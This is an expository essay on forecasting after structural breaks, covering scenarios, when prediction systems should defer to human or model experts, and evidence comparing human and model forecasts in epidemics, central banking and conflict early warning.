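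The choice of scenarios can mislead too. The Bank's three scenarios combined low energy prices with weak knock-on effects and high energy prices with strong ones, so readers couldn't tell how much each contributed. Taylor showed all nine combinations and found that energy prices accounted for most of the difference in the first year, while the strength of the knock-on effects mattered more in the second and third. Taylor also said that people tend to take the middle of three scenarios as the forecast, even when the forecaster says otherwise. The Bank's traditional assumptions would have given a path between scenarios A and B.

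Taylor also defended the fan chart, arguing that it reminded readers how uncertain the forecast was. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It found the Bank's inflation fans relatively well calibrated and its growth fans less so. A statistical method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. These results suggest improving the probabilities instead of abolishing them, but they don't answer Bernanke's complaint that the public ignored the charts.

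### What a scenario can replace

After a break, forecasters can use scenarios instead of a single forecast that nobody believes. Scenarios suit planning because users can work out in advance what to do in each case and which signs to watch for. For example, an advisory system asked about a pay offer in April 2026 could recommend one figure if energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets and a mid-year review if they didn't.

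But scenarios can't replace probabilities. Suppose a firm would lose £10 million in scenario C and could insure against the loss for £1 million. If the firm cares only about expected cost, the insurance is worth buying when the probability of C is above 10%. The scenario helps the firm estimate the loss but not its probability. Bank staff set the energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, but the probability of the whole scenario also depends on how wages and other prices respond. Taylor suggested publishing rough probabilities with the scenarios. That would help the firm decide and let outsiders score the Bank's judgement over time.

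Without probabilities, a scenario is hard to prove wrong. If energy prices don't follow the assumed path, the forecaster can say that the assumptions didn't hold. The fair test is to rerun the scenario with the actual energy prices and see what error is left, as Bernanke recommended doing for past forecasts. A forecaster that replaces its predictions with scenarios should keep making a central forecast with probabilities, at least internally. Otherwise it will have no errors to monitor and no way of telling when its model has started working again.

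## When a system should hand a forecast to a person

With intercept corrections, shorter memories and scenarios, the system still makes the forecast. Handing the forecast to a person helps only if the person's error is smaller than the system's by enough to justify asking. This is hard to judge after a regime change, because usually nobody knows either error.

### From abstaining to deferring

The simplest case is a system that can only answer or abstain. In 1970 C. K. Chow (not the Gregory Chow of the break test) assigned a fixed penalty to abstaining, and *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) applies this idea to numerical predictions, where the penalty for answering is the expected squared error. If the penalty for abstaining is 2, the system should answer when its expected squared error is 1 and abstain when it is 3. A manager who can't choose a penalty can instead fix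 the share of cases that the system may decline, as *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) does, and derive the threshold from that share.

This theory applies the threshold to the variance of the outcome because it assumes the forecast is right on average. A location shift adds the square of the bias to the expected squared error but may leave the variance unchanged, in which case a system that checks only the variance will keep answering.

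Deferral replaces the fixed price with an actual alternative. The system should hand a case over when

$$\text{expert's expected squared error} + \text{fee} < \text{system's expected squared error}.$$

Suppose the model's errors have a variance of 1, the expert's have a variance of 2, and neither is biased. The user would accept 0.5 more squared error to avoid one consultation. Counting that 0.5, consulting has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 1 for the model's own forecast, so the model keeps the case. If a break biases the model by $b$, its expected loss rises to $1 + b^2$. Consulting becomes the better choice once $b^2$ exceeds 1.5, or a bias of about 1.22. With a bias of 2, keeping the case has an expected loss of 5, twice that of consulting.

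This example assumes that the break doesn't affect the expert. If the expert acquires the same bias, both sides of the comparison grow by $b^2$, and the model should keep the case however large the break is. Large model errors alone therefore don't justify handing a forecast to a person.

### Systems that never defer

The system has to estimate its own expected error, and after a break that estimate may be out of date. A model with a bias of 2 that still relies on errors from the old regime computes an expected error of 1, compares it with 2.5, and keeps every case. If it instead averages its last 52 weekly squared errors, the average after $k$ weeks in the new regime is about $1 + 4k/52$, which doesn't pass 2.5 until week 20. A ten-week average passes it in four weeks, but bad luck will occasionally cause a handover.

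*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists this among the ways confidence-based deferral can fail. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested seven systems that look for glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina and are meant to hand off the cases they are likely to get wrong. Two had learned a deferral rule from examples, and five deferred when their estimated uncertainty was high. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, one of the learned rules handed off images the system had classified correctly and kept those it had classified incorrectly. Most of the uncertainty-based systems chose better but were overconfident. On photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none of the systems classified well enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

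*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a safeguard in which a separate detector sends unfamiliar cases straight to the person. But the detector doesn't check whether the person would forecast those cases better than the model, and they may be just as unfamiliar to the person. A large change in the inputs can also be harmless, as it was for the traffic forecasts, so an alarm based on forecast errors, such as a CUSUM, is a better trigger.

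### Deferral with a hidden regime

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, built a system that updates the comparison after every outcome. It explains the data with three things that nobody observes directly:

- a regime, which switches between a few settings and determines how the other two evolve and how noisy the data are
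- a shared state, which moves the outcome and the experts' forecasts together
- a private state for each expert, which covers whatever is peculiar to that expert

This model is fitted to an archive of every available expert's forecasts and the corresponding outcomes. Once in use, the system receives every outcome but only the forecasts it pays for. Before each decision, it calculates the expected cost of using each expert's forecast or its own, and chooses the option with the lowest.

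For an expert's forecast $H$ and an outcome $Y$, the expected squared error is

$$(\text{mean of } H - \text{mean of } Y)^2 + \text{Var}(H) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(H, Y).$$

Suppose the expert's forecast $H$ and the outcome $Y$ have the same mean and each have a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 0.4 if their covariance is 0.8. The system can calculate this error before consulting the expert, because the archive shows how closely the expert's forecasts usually follow the outcome.

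Consulting one expert also updates the system's predictions of what the others would forecast. Suppose that, within the current regime, the forecasts of experts A and B each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If A's forecast is 2 points higher than predicted, the system raises its prediction of B's forecast by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. The variance of that prediction falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 without the system consulting B. The system can therefore keep updating its estimate for an expert who is unavailable. In a test in which experts left and came back, doing this instead of resetting the estimate lowered the loss on the first 20 forecasts after each return from 1.99 to 1.73 on one series.

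Montreuil and colleagues tested the system on temperatures in three cities against eight methods that learn the cost of each option from feedback. The cost in the table is the average squared error plus fees.

| City | Fee | Forecasts handed over | Cost | Cost of best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.22 | 8 of 472 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Jena | 0 | All | 2.502 | 2.768 |
| Melbourne | 0 | All | 2.321 | 2.360 |

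Only the Delhi test shows whether the system can choose when to defer. Its own forecasts had an average squared error of 0.968, so the eight consultations reduced the loss by about 1.4%. In Jena and Melbourne, consulting had no fee and the system always did it, so those results show only how well it chose between experts. Raising the fee in Jena reduced the share of forecasts handed over from 100% with no fee to 61% at a fee of 0.8 and zero at 6.4.

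The study identifies no lasting break in these temperature series. Its test of regime switching used artificial data in which the better expert changed with the regime. In that test, a system that allowed for switching had a 43% lower cost than one that didn't. But the team gave the system the true parameters of both regimes, so the result shows the value of knowing the regimes in advance and gives little evidence about learning a new one.

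### When the experts are other models

In research on deferral, an "expert" can be any outside source of answers. The experts in the temperature tests were four ridge regressions, simple linear formulas that predict from past values, and no people took part.

A fixed formula is unaffected by fatigue, always uses the same method, and can be used to produce a forecast for every past date with little effort. The switching method depends on having such a record of forecasts. To build one for people, an agency would have to collect each person's forecasts regularly, including in quiet periods when the model was doing well. The results therefore support switching between models after a break much more strongly than they support handing the forecast to a person.

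The method's other assumptions limit its use. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it has no ready-made description of a regime missing from the archive. It requires each outcome to arrive before the next decision, which rules out weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead. It also assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change the outcome, which is true for the weather but doubtful when a central bank uses the forecast to set interest rates.

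### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert who is always wrong in the same way can still be worth consulting if the system corrects for the error. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 1.5 degrees too high with a variance of 0.5, the fee for consulting it is 0.5, and the system's own expected squared error is 2. Without correction, the expected loss from consulting, including the fee, is 2.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.25, so the system should use its own forecast. If it subtracts the 1.5 degrees, the loss falls to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it should consult the model.

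The method chooses a correction formula before it consults an expert, then applies the formula to the gap between the expert's answer and the system's own forecast. It learns the formula from earlier consultations, which creates another way to get stuck. Consulting appears at first to produce a loss of 3.25, and a system that stops consulting for this reason never learns that the loss could fall to 1. The method therefore limits the influence of early losses and gives a bonus to experts it has little data on.

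On one artificial series and three temperature series, the method's costs were 2% to 7% lower than those of the best rival that used the experts' answers unchanged. The correction probably explains most of this reduction, since a standard selection method given the same corrections did equally well on three of the four series. The experts were again models or simulated sensors.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that the best correction follows a fixed rule, and a break can change that rule. Suppose a panel of economists forecasts inflation 1 point too high in calm years and 2 points too low after a shift. Subtracting the usual 1 point after the shift makes its forecast 3 points too low and raises its squared bias from 4 to 9. When an alarm goes off, a system should stop applying old corrections until it has checked them against new outcomes. Human forecasters may also notice the corrections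 and start to compensate for them.

### Learning how good the expert is now

After a regime change, nobody has a record of how the expert performs under the new conditions. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) notes that if experts behave differently than they did in training, a system will give them cases that the machine would handle better and keep cases that they would handle better.

A new record takes time to build. If an expert's errors are unbiased and normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from $n$ cases has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 50% after eight cases and 25% after 32. An expert whose true error variance is 2 could easily appear to have a variance of 1 or 3 after eight cases, which take two years to collect if forecasts are quarterly.

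One response is to track the expert's recent results. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system accounts for the time and the expert's latest results. It was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time, in an image recognition test with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people over a session. But most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern beforehand, and withholding all feedback during use lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Nobody can learn such a pattern in advance for a new regime. Mou and colleagues also assume that the task stays the same, whereas a break can change both the task and the expert's skill.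 *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the experts' availability change too, in a simulation where their accuracy drifts between perfect and random.

A system also gets incomplete feedback on the cases it keeps. A diagnostic system may never receive the correct diagnosis. A forecasting system receives the outcome either way, but not the forecast a person would have made, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when its expert has improved. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather this information. A system that makes 50 state forecasts a week and hands over a random 5% would collect 32 cases in about 13 weeks, though during a national wave these would be worth far fewer than 32 independent results. Agencies could also ask their staff to record forecasts on a fixed schedule, which would supply the archive that the switching method needs.

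### When many cases arrive at once

A regime change tends to produce many difficult cases when the people who could handle them are busiest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that can answer a question itself or queue it for experts. The experiments assign penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a case waits. In each round the experts have a 35% chance of clearing one case, and the queue holds at most eight.

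When no cases are waiting, a new case handed to a person waits about 1.9 rounds on average. Handing it over carries a loss of about 0.31, so it is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 31% chance of being wrong. When seven cases are already waiting, a new one waits about 22 rounds and the loss rises to about 0.91, so the model should keep any answer with less than a 91% chance of being wrong. The actual thresholds may be higher, because handing over a case can also delay later ones. Once eight cases are waiting, the system can't hand over any more.

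A system that follows this rule in a crisis will keep many forecasts that are probably wrong. That may be the best use of a few overworked experts, but it doesn't make those forecasts acceptable. Users should be able to see which forecasts the system would have handed over if an expert had been free.

The queue also slows learning, because in this setting the system gets feedback on an answer only after an expert has reviewed it. If the first few reviews of one kind of case happen to go well, the system may stop sending such cases and never get the feedback that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. They measured a model's confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. Treating the agreement rate as the model's accuracy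 on those questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method, although it worked fairly well on mathematics questions.

The analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. After a break, a long record of successful reviews would keep the system confident for too long, so an alarm should also make the system discard old reviews.

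### Handing over single cases or the whole task

Case-by-case deferral suits faults that affect only some forecasts. For example, a model might work well in most counties but fail in the few that have just changed their testing rules. A regime change is more likely to break an assumption behind every forecast. The system's estimates of its own errors then all become unreliable at once, so it can't use them to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Handing over the whole task when an outside alarm goes off is safer, provided the person or fallback is at least as good as the system.

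People can't take over the same volume of work, though. At ten minutes each, 3,000 county forecasts would take 500 hours every week. The task has to be smaller. A person could, for example, choose one growth rate that a simple model applies to every county. The Bank of England's committee did something similar in 2023 and 2024, when it added its own allowance for persistent inflation. But a mistake in that one judgement affects every forecast.

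### What the person needs to receive

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a person who receives a case will treat it as if there were no AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. For conditions that the AI system had mostly judged wrongly, they found:

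| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 62% | 31% |
| The system's predictions | 50% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions seems to have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. A forecasting dashboard that leaves some states blank while showing numbers for others could mislead people in the same way. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason to practise handovers before a crisis.

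The notice should therefore explain what went wrong. Take the inflation model whose average moved from 2% to 6%, and suppose that the shift came at the start of 2021 and an alarm followed a year later. A useful handover might read:

- Last reliable date: errors looked normal until the end of 2020, give or take two quarters.
- Failed assumption: inflation returns to 2%.
- Recent errors: the last four forecasts were too low by 0.5, 1.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points.
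- Fallback forecast: inflation stays at its latest rate of 4.4%, which is too low if it is still climbing.

The person can use the estimated date of the break to identify earlier forecasts that others may still be relying on. The date needs a margin of error because detectors often misjudge when a break began. The failed assumption is what the person needs to judge, and the errors are a rough guide to how large a correction to consider.

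The fallback forecast is the most debatable item. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred to them. Participants did better when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the system was right only half the time, and a sound fallback should be more useful than that. Even so, people may stay too close to any number they see first. The person could take a few minutes to write down an estimate before opening the fallback, though neither experiment tested this.

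## Whether people forecast better than models after a break

The usual argument for having a person make a forecast is that people can use facts that no model contains. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this will ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

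A lockdown or a new testing rule affects every forecast at once. A person can read about it on the day it is announced, but a model fitted to case counts can't account for it until the counts change.

Meehl mostly argued in favour of formulas, though, and people may see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a model's yes/no forecasts are right 90% of the time in ordinary cases and always wrong when there is a real broken leg. Overriding the model gains one correct forecast in a broken-leg case but loses 0.8 on average in an ordinary case, because it spoils 0.9 correct forecasts and fixes 0.1. Overrides therefore improve accuracy overall only if people can tell real changes from noise well enough that more than about 44% of their overrides (0.8/1.8) respond to a real one.

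### Telling a real change from noise

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested this on 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer drew coloured balls from a mostly red bin, and before each draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each of ten balls, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. The screen always showed the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and how far the bins differed (60%, 75% or 90% of the balls had the bin's main colour), so participants had all the information they needed to calculate the right answer. A proper scoring rule set their pay. They earned $11.62 on average, while perfect calculation would have earned $14.23.

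Massey and Wu call the main fault system neglect, meaning that people react to the balls and pay too little attention to the system that produces them. Massey and Wu fitted a formula to the answers to estimate the values participants were in effect using. The strength of a blue ball is how many times as likely it is to come from the blue bin as from the red one.

| Quantity | True value | Value implied by the answers |
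|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch per draw | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |
| Strength of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.5 |

Suppose the first two balls are blue. With a 5% chance of a switch and similar bins, the correct probability that a switch has happened is 17%, but the implied values give 29%. With a 20% chance and very different bins, the correct probability is 96%, but the implied values give 82%. People tend to overreact when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and to underreact when changes are common and signals are clear.

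This pattern is relative. In the raw answers, the typical participant underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations. Underreaction was greatest where the environment was least stable and the signals were clearest, conditions that reasonably describe some crises.

Practice doesn't help much. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) had 240 students each go through 20 series in a single environment, and told them after each series when the regime had changed. System neglect shrank only modestly, and average performance didn't improve, except in some of the environments with clear signals. Few professional forecasters will see 20 regime changes in a career, and fewer still will learn the exact date of each one.

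The pattern also appears in tasks closer to real forecasting. Li and colleagues report that Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found it in 2011 in time series whose level changes continuously, as demand for a product does. In a simple version of that task, the best forecast moves part of the way towards each new sales figure. The right share is about 10% if the underlying level typically moves by a tenth as much as the noise, and 62% if it moves by as much as the noise. A manager who always moves 40% of the way will overreact to the steady product and underreact to the unstable one. Seifert, Ulu and Guha found a similar pattern in 2023 when people set prices ahead of a possible regime change.

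These experiments compare people with a perfect calculation that uses the true chance of a change. Working models don't have that number either. A CUSUM with fixed settings reacts the same way in every environment until someone changes them, which is a complete form of system neglect. The experiments therefore show where human judgement goes wrong, but not whether people forecast worse than working models.

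### People against models in the pandemic

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared the two kinds of forecast in real time between October 2020 and March 2021. Researchers and volunteers used a web page to forecast weekly cases and deaths, giving a central figure and a range. The team averaged their answers into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of about five models, on average, that other teams had submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub.

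The table shows weighted interval scores two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's score. Figures below 1 are better than the ensemble.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that extends the latest growth rate | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that derives deaths from earlier cases | n/a | 1.22 |

The crowd did best on cases, and the German data suggest why. A partial lockdown began in early November 2020, stricter testing criteria followed on 11 November, and cases stopped rising. All the forecasts missed the turn and overshot, but the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues think the crowd's forecasters may have known about both measures.

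The testing change is an example of a broken leg. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports that Germany's public health institute warned on 18 November that the case counts for 9–15 November were only partly comparable with those of earlier weeks. A person could read that warning and discount part of the slowdown, but the case counts alone did not reveal the testing change.

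The advantage was modest. In the first ten weeks, the crowd's score for German cases two weeks ahead was 22,157, better than the official ensemble's 25,017, but one of the German models did better still, at 21,058. One week ahead, that model and the ensemble both beat the crowd. Two weeks ahead in Poland, the crowd and the ensemble scored about the same. Beating the ensemble is still useful, because nobody knew in October which single model would be best.

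The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the intervals would have needed to be about 2.2 and 3.3 times as wide to contain 90% of outcomes. People had narrowed the web page's default range.

The crowd was also small, with a typical forecast combining the answers of six people. Most participants took part only once, and the only two who forecast every week were authors of the study. The result shows that a few informed people can compete with a small ensemble, but another group of the same size might do worse.

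The crowd clearly did worse than the models on deaths, probably because a model can calculate the delay between cases and deaths better than people can guess it. Later work supports this result less firmly than the result on cases. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a follow-up in the summer of 2021 in which a human ensemble did about as well as the European Forecast Hub's ensemble on both cases and deaths, although the ranking depended on scoring details.

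The evidence is less favourable to people when the regime is truly new. Bosse and colleagues cite a study by Farrow and others in which people beat computer models on two American influenza seasons but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was largely new to the Americas. Influenza forecasters could draw on many earlier seasons. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which both experts and laypeople typically underestimated its first-year impact on the UK, though the experts were closer and better calibrated.

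Another drawback of human forecasts for policymakers is that people factor in the measures they expect. If forecasters expect a lockdown and therefore predict few cases, a minister might read the low figure as a reason not to impose one. Bosse and colleagues warn about this and suspect that it is hard to get people to leave such expectations out. A model that only extends the current growth rate predicts badly in this situation, but it shows the minister more clearly what would happen without action.

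### Judgement at central banks

Economic forecasters rarely work without models, so the comparison is between models alone and models plus judgement. The Bank of England compared its published forecasts for 2015–25 with several alternatives, including an autoregression and a mechanical run of COMPASS, its own main model. It concluded that none would have outperformed its judgement-based forecasts over the decade, but the detailed results vary a lot. The table shows each model's typical error as a multiple of the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank's forecasts were more accurate.

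| Forecast | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank attributes its large advantage in forecasting current GDP to staff judgement during the pandemic. Long before the official figures for spring 2020 came out, everyone could see that shops and restaurants had closed. But judgement doesn't explain all of the advantage, because the Bank's short-term forecasts also use surveys and monthly data that the autoregression doesn't use.

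For unemployment, however, the autoregression did better than the Bank. Its typical error in the current quarter was less than a third of the Bank's. This was partly because of the furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of workers whose firms had no work for them. The Bank's forecasts assumed that the scheme would end on the announced date, but the government kept changing the date. The staff had relevant information that the autoregression lacked, but such information helps a forecaster only if it stays true for the forecast period.

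In forecasts two and three years ahead, judgement made almost no difference to accuracy for GDP or inflation, and COMPASS was slightly more accurate on inflation. The comparison slightly favours COMPASS because the Bank used a recent version that handles energy better. Even so, judgement did not correct the longer forecasts after 2021, when the committee's and the models' forecasts all showed inflation returning to 2% too soon.

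The Czech National Bank has compared its economists with a machine-learning model, and its governor presented the results in a lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the model is a random forest, which averages 1,000 simple models, each using a random part of the data. Given the same data on the same day, the random forest estimated quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the economists.

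The gap between the economists and the machine is far too small to matter over the 15 or so quarters since the comparison began in 2023. The economists could also consult all of the bank's models, so the result doesn't show how well they would forecast unaided, but it does suggest that their judgement added almost nothing in ordinary quarters. The governor expects the machine to outperform the economists soon.

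The comparison can't show who would have done better in 2020, because the bank only added machine learning in 2023. Other methods provide a little evidence. The Czech National Bank's *The Rushin economic activity index* presents an index that, by the bank's account, estimated GDP well even during the pandemic. In April 2020, T. Adam and A. Michl published a first estimate of the economic damage, based on electricity consumption. Electricity use falls when factories close, so a model that receives such data can detect a lockdown within days. Part of the apparent advantage of human judgement therefore comes from having data the model lacks, and it shrinks once the model gets the same data.

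Language models could in principle read the news too. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* tested OpenAI's o1 and Grok 2 on medium-term inflation. According to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*, the test covered 2019 to 2024, and the bank concluded that such models couldn't yet replace traditional methods. Both models date from 2024, so that conclusion may no longer hold. But in the more recent experiment by Karkar and Chopra, news improved forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, which is a reason not to assume that a model with access to the news will use it well.

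### Adjustments that hide a break

Judgement can also delay the discovery of a break. In his review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Bernanke warned that small successive adjustments and ad hoc judgement can hide structural change. Each may be sensible by itself, but together they make a broken model appear to work.

Suppose average inflation has moved from 2% to 6%, and staff using the inflation model add the missing 0.8 points to the next quarter's forecast every time, calling it a temporary factor. The published one-quarter forecasts, which people check first, are now right on average, so a CUSUM of their errors won't signal a break. But the year-ahead forecast is still about 2 points too low, because the staff haven't corrected the model itself.

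An agency can fix this with little effort by saving the model's unadjusted forecast every time, next to the published one, and monitoring both. If the unadjusted errors are consistently in one direction while the published errors aren't, the forecasters' adjustments are compensating for a break. The agency can also use this record to measure how much the adjustments help, and whether some forecasters make better adjustments than others.

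Judgement can still be a good response to a break. The Bank's allowance for persistent inflation in 2023 and 2024 was also an adjustment, and it reduced the errors. But that allowance was explicit and rested on a stated view of how the economy had changed, which made it much easier to challenge than a series of small unexplained additions.

### Noticing that an adviser has got worse

A person who receives forecasts or advice from a system has to notice when it stops being reliable. This is much like the task with the coloured balls, with the system's mistakes in place of the blue balls. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of breaking before each forecast. The table gives the correct probability, after a run of mistakes, that each of two such systems has broken.

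| Mistakes in a row | Accurate system (wrong 10% of the time, 50% once broken) | Poor system (wrong 40% of the time, 60% once broken) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3% |
| 2 | 38% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | 13% |

Three mistakes in a row are strong evidence of a break if the system is usually accurate, but weak evidence if it is usually poor. People who neglect this difference in accuracy will treat the two runs too much alike. They will abandon the poor system too readily and trust the accurate one for too long. The second error is worrying because people rely most on the most accurate systems. This prediction comes from experiments with balls, though, and people may behave differently with an AI adviser.

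Experiments have found that people can rely on algorithms too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues relied too much on their system's wrong predictions. Because that system was unreliable on certain conditions from the start, the experiment didn't test how quickly people notice that a system they have good reason to trust has become worse.

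System neglect suggests that a warning should do the calculation for the user, rather than just print the system's usual error rate and its recent mistakes. Massey and Wu's participants had the equivalent numbers on the screen the whole time and still gave them too little weight. A warning could say: "This system is normally wrong one time in ten. After three mistakes in a row, the chance that something has changed is about 77%." The 77% depends on the assumed 2%, so whoever runs the system has to choose that number and justify it.

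### Which breaks favour people

People have the best chance of forecasting better than a model when a break has a visible cause, the data don't yet reflect the break, and the forecast covers only the next few weeks or months. Lockdowns and changes in testing fit this description. The advantage is temporary, because each new observation adds to the model's data some of what people already know. Any decision to hand forecasting over to people after such a break should therefore have a review date.

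Models do better than people when the outcome follows from something already measured, as deaths follow from cases. They are also the safer choice when a shift is small relative to the noise and nobody has announced a cause, because people then tend to see changes that aren't there. When a break has no precedent, both people and models have little relevant evidence, and the records on chikungunya and early COVID-19 give little reason to expect people to do better by default.

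Often the best choice is to combine human and model forecasts. Adding the crowd and the growth-rate model to the German and Polish ensemble improved its score for cases two weeks ahead by 10%. For deaths, adding them made the score 1% worse at two weeks and 5% worse at four. But a forecast can improve the ensemble even if it scores worse on its own. The model that derived deaths from cases scored 22% worse than the ensemble, but adding it alone would have made the ensemble better at every horizon.

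This happens because different forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 1 and a person's have a variance of 1.5, with no bias in either. A simple average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 0.93 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 1.18 if it is 0.9. The average is better than the model alone only if the correlation is below about 0.6. A person who starts from the model's forecast and adjusts it will usually make nearly the same errors as the model, so an agency that wants to combine the two should collect the person's forecast before showing them the model's.

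A more ambitious way to combine people and models is to give each the part of the forecast it does best. In the British study of 2021, some participants forecast only the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and a simulation turned their answers into forecasts of cases and deaths. These forecasts did about as well as direct human forecasts for cases but worse for deaths, so dividing the work this way does not guarantee improvement.

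A simpler division would take the central forecast from people and the width of the interval from their past errors. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening human intervals in this way, because the crowd's central forecasts were good but its ranges were far too narrow. The correction requires a record of the same people's earlier forecasts, and those errors may come from calmer times. It would still have clearly improved the crowd's intervals, which missed almost half the outcomes two weeks ahead.

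## Conflict and security warning

Economic and epidemic forecasters get new errors to learn from every week or quarter. Forecasters of war get far fewer, and those they get are less reliable:

- New wars are rare. A system can be right about a peaceful country for decades without showing that it could predict a war there.
- Death counts arrive late, and people dispute them. ACLED's *Conflict Watchlist 2024* (2024), from an organization that records political violence worldwide, put deaths in Sudan's war at over 13,000 after nine months. It called this conservative because of the limits of real-time reporting.
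- Fighting can cut off reporting. When journalists flee and phone networks fail, a fall in recorded violence may mean that fewer people are left to report it.
- Opponents adapt. A virus doesn't behave differently because an agency counts cases, but an army that knows satellites are watching its railways can move by road.

### How conflict forecasting systems work

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Each month it forecasts deaths in conflicts that involve a government, for every country, up to three years ahead. Uppsala University's *The VIEWS early-warning system* describes a finer forecast for Africa and the Middle East, on a grid of squares about 55 km across. The inputs include past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions.

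The headline figures are averages, which can mislead when a war may either continue or stop. In December 2025, VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, compared with 59,600 recorded so far in 2025. PRIO (2025) notes that the model accounts for the possibility that the war ends, and that its forecasts tend to be conservative. A 47% chance of another year like 2025 and a 53% chance of almost no deaths would give the same average, although neither outcome is close to it.

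ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of violent events instead of deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it covers battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every province of every country, for the next six four-week periods. Its inputs include recent violence in the province and its neighbours, peace agreements, population and infant mortality. The model consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A final step adjusts the forecasts so that the provincial figures add up to the national ones, and the national figures to the global one.

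CAST also gives a high and a low figure for each forecast. ACLED derives these from the model's past errors with a form of conformal prediction. A weakness of this method is that the range is narrowest where a new war would be most surprising. In a province that has been peaceful since the data begin in 2018, every past error is close to zero, so the high figure is too.

### Continuing wars and new ones

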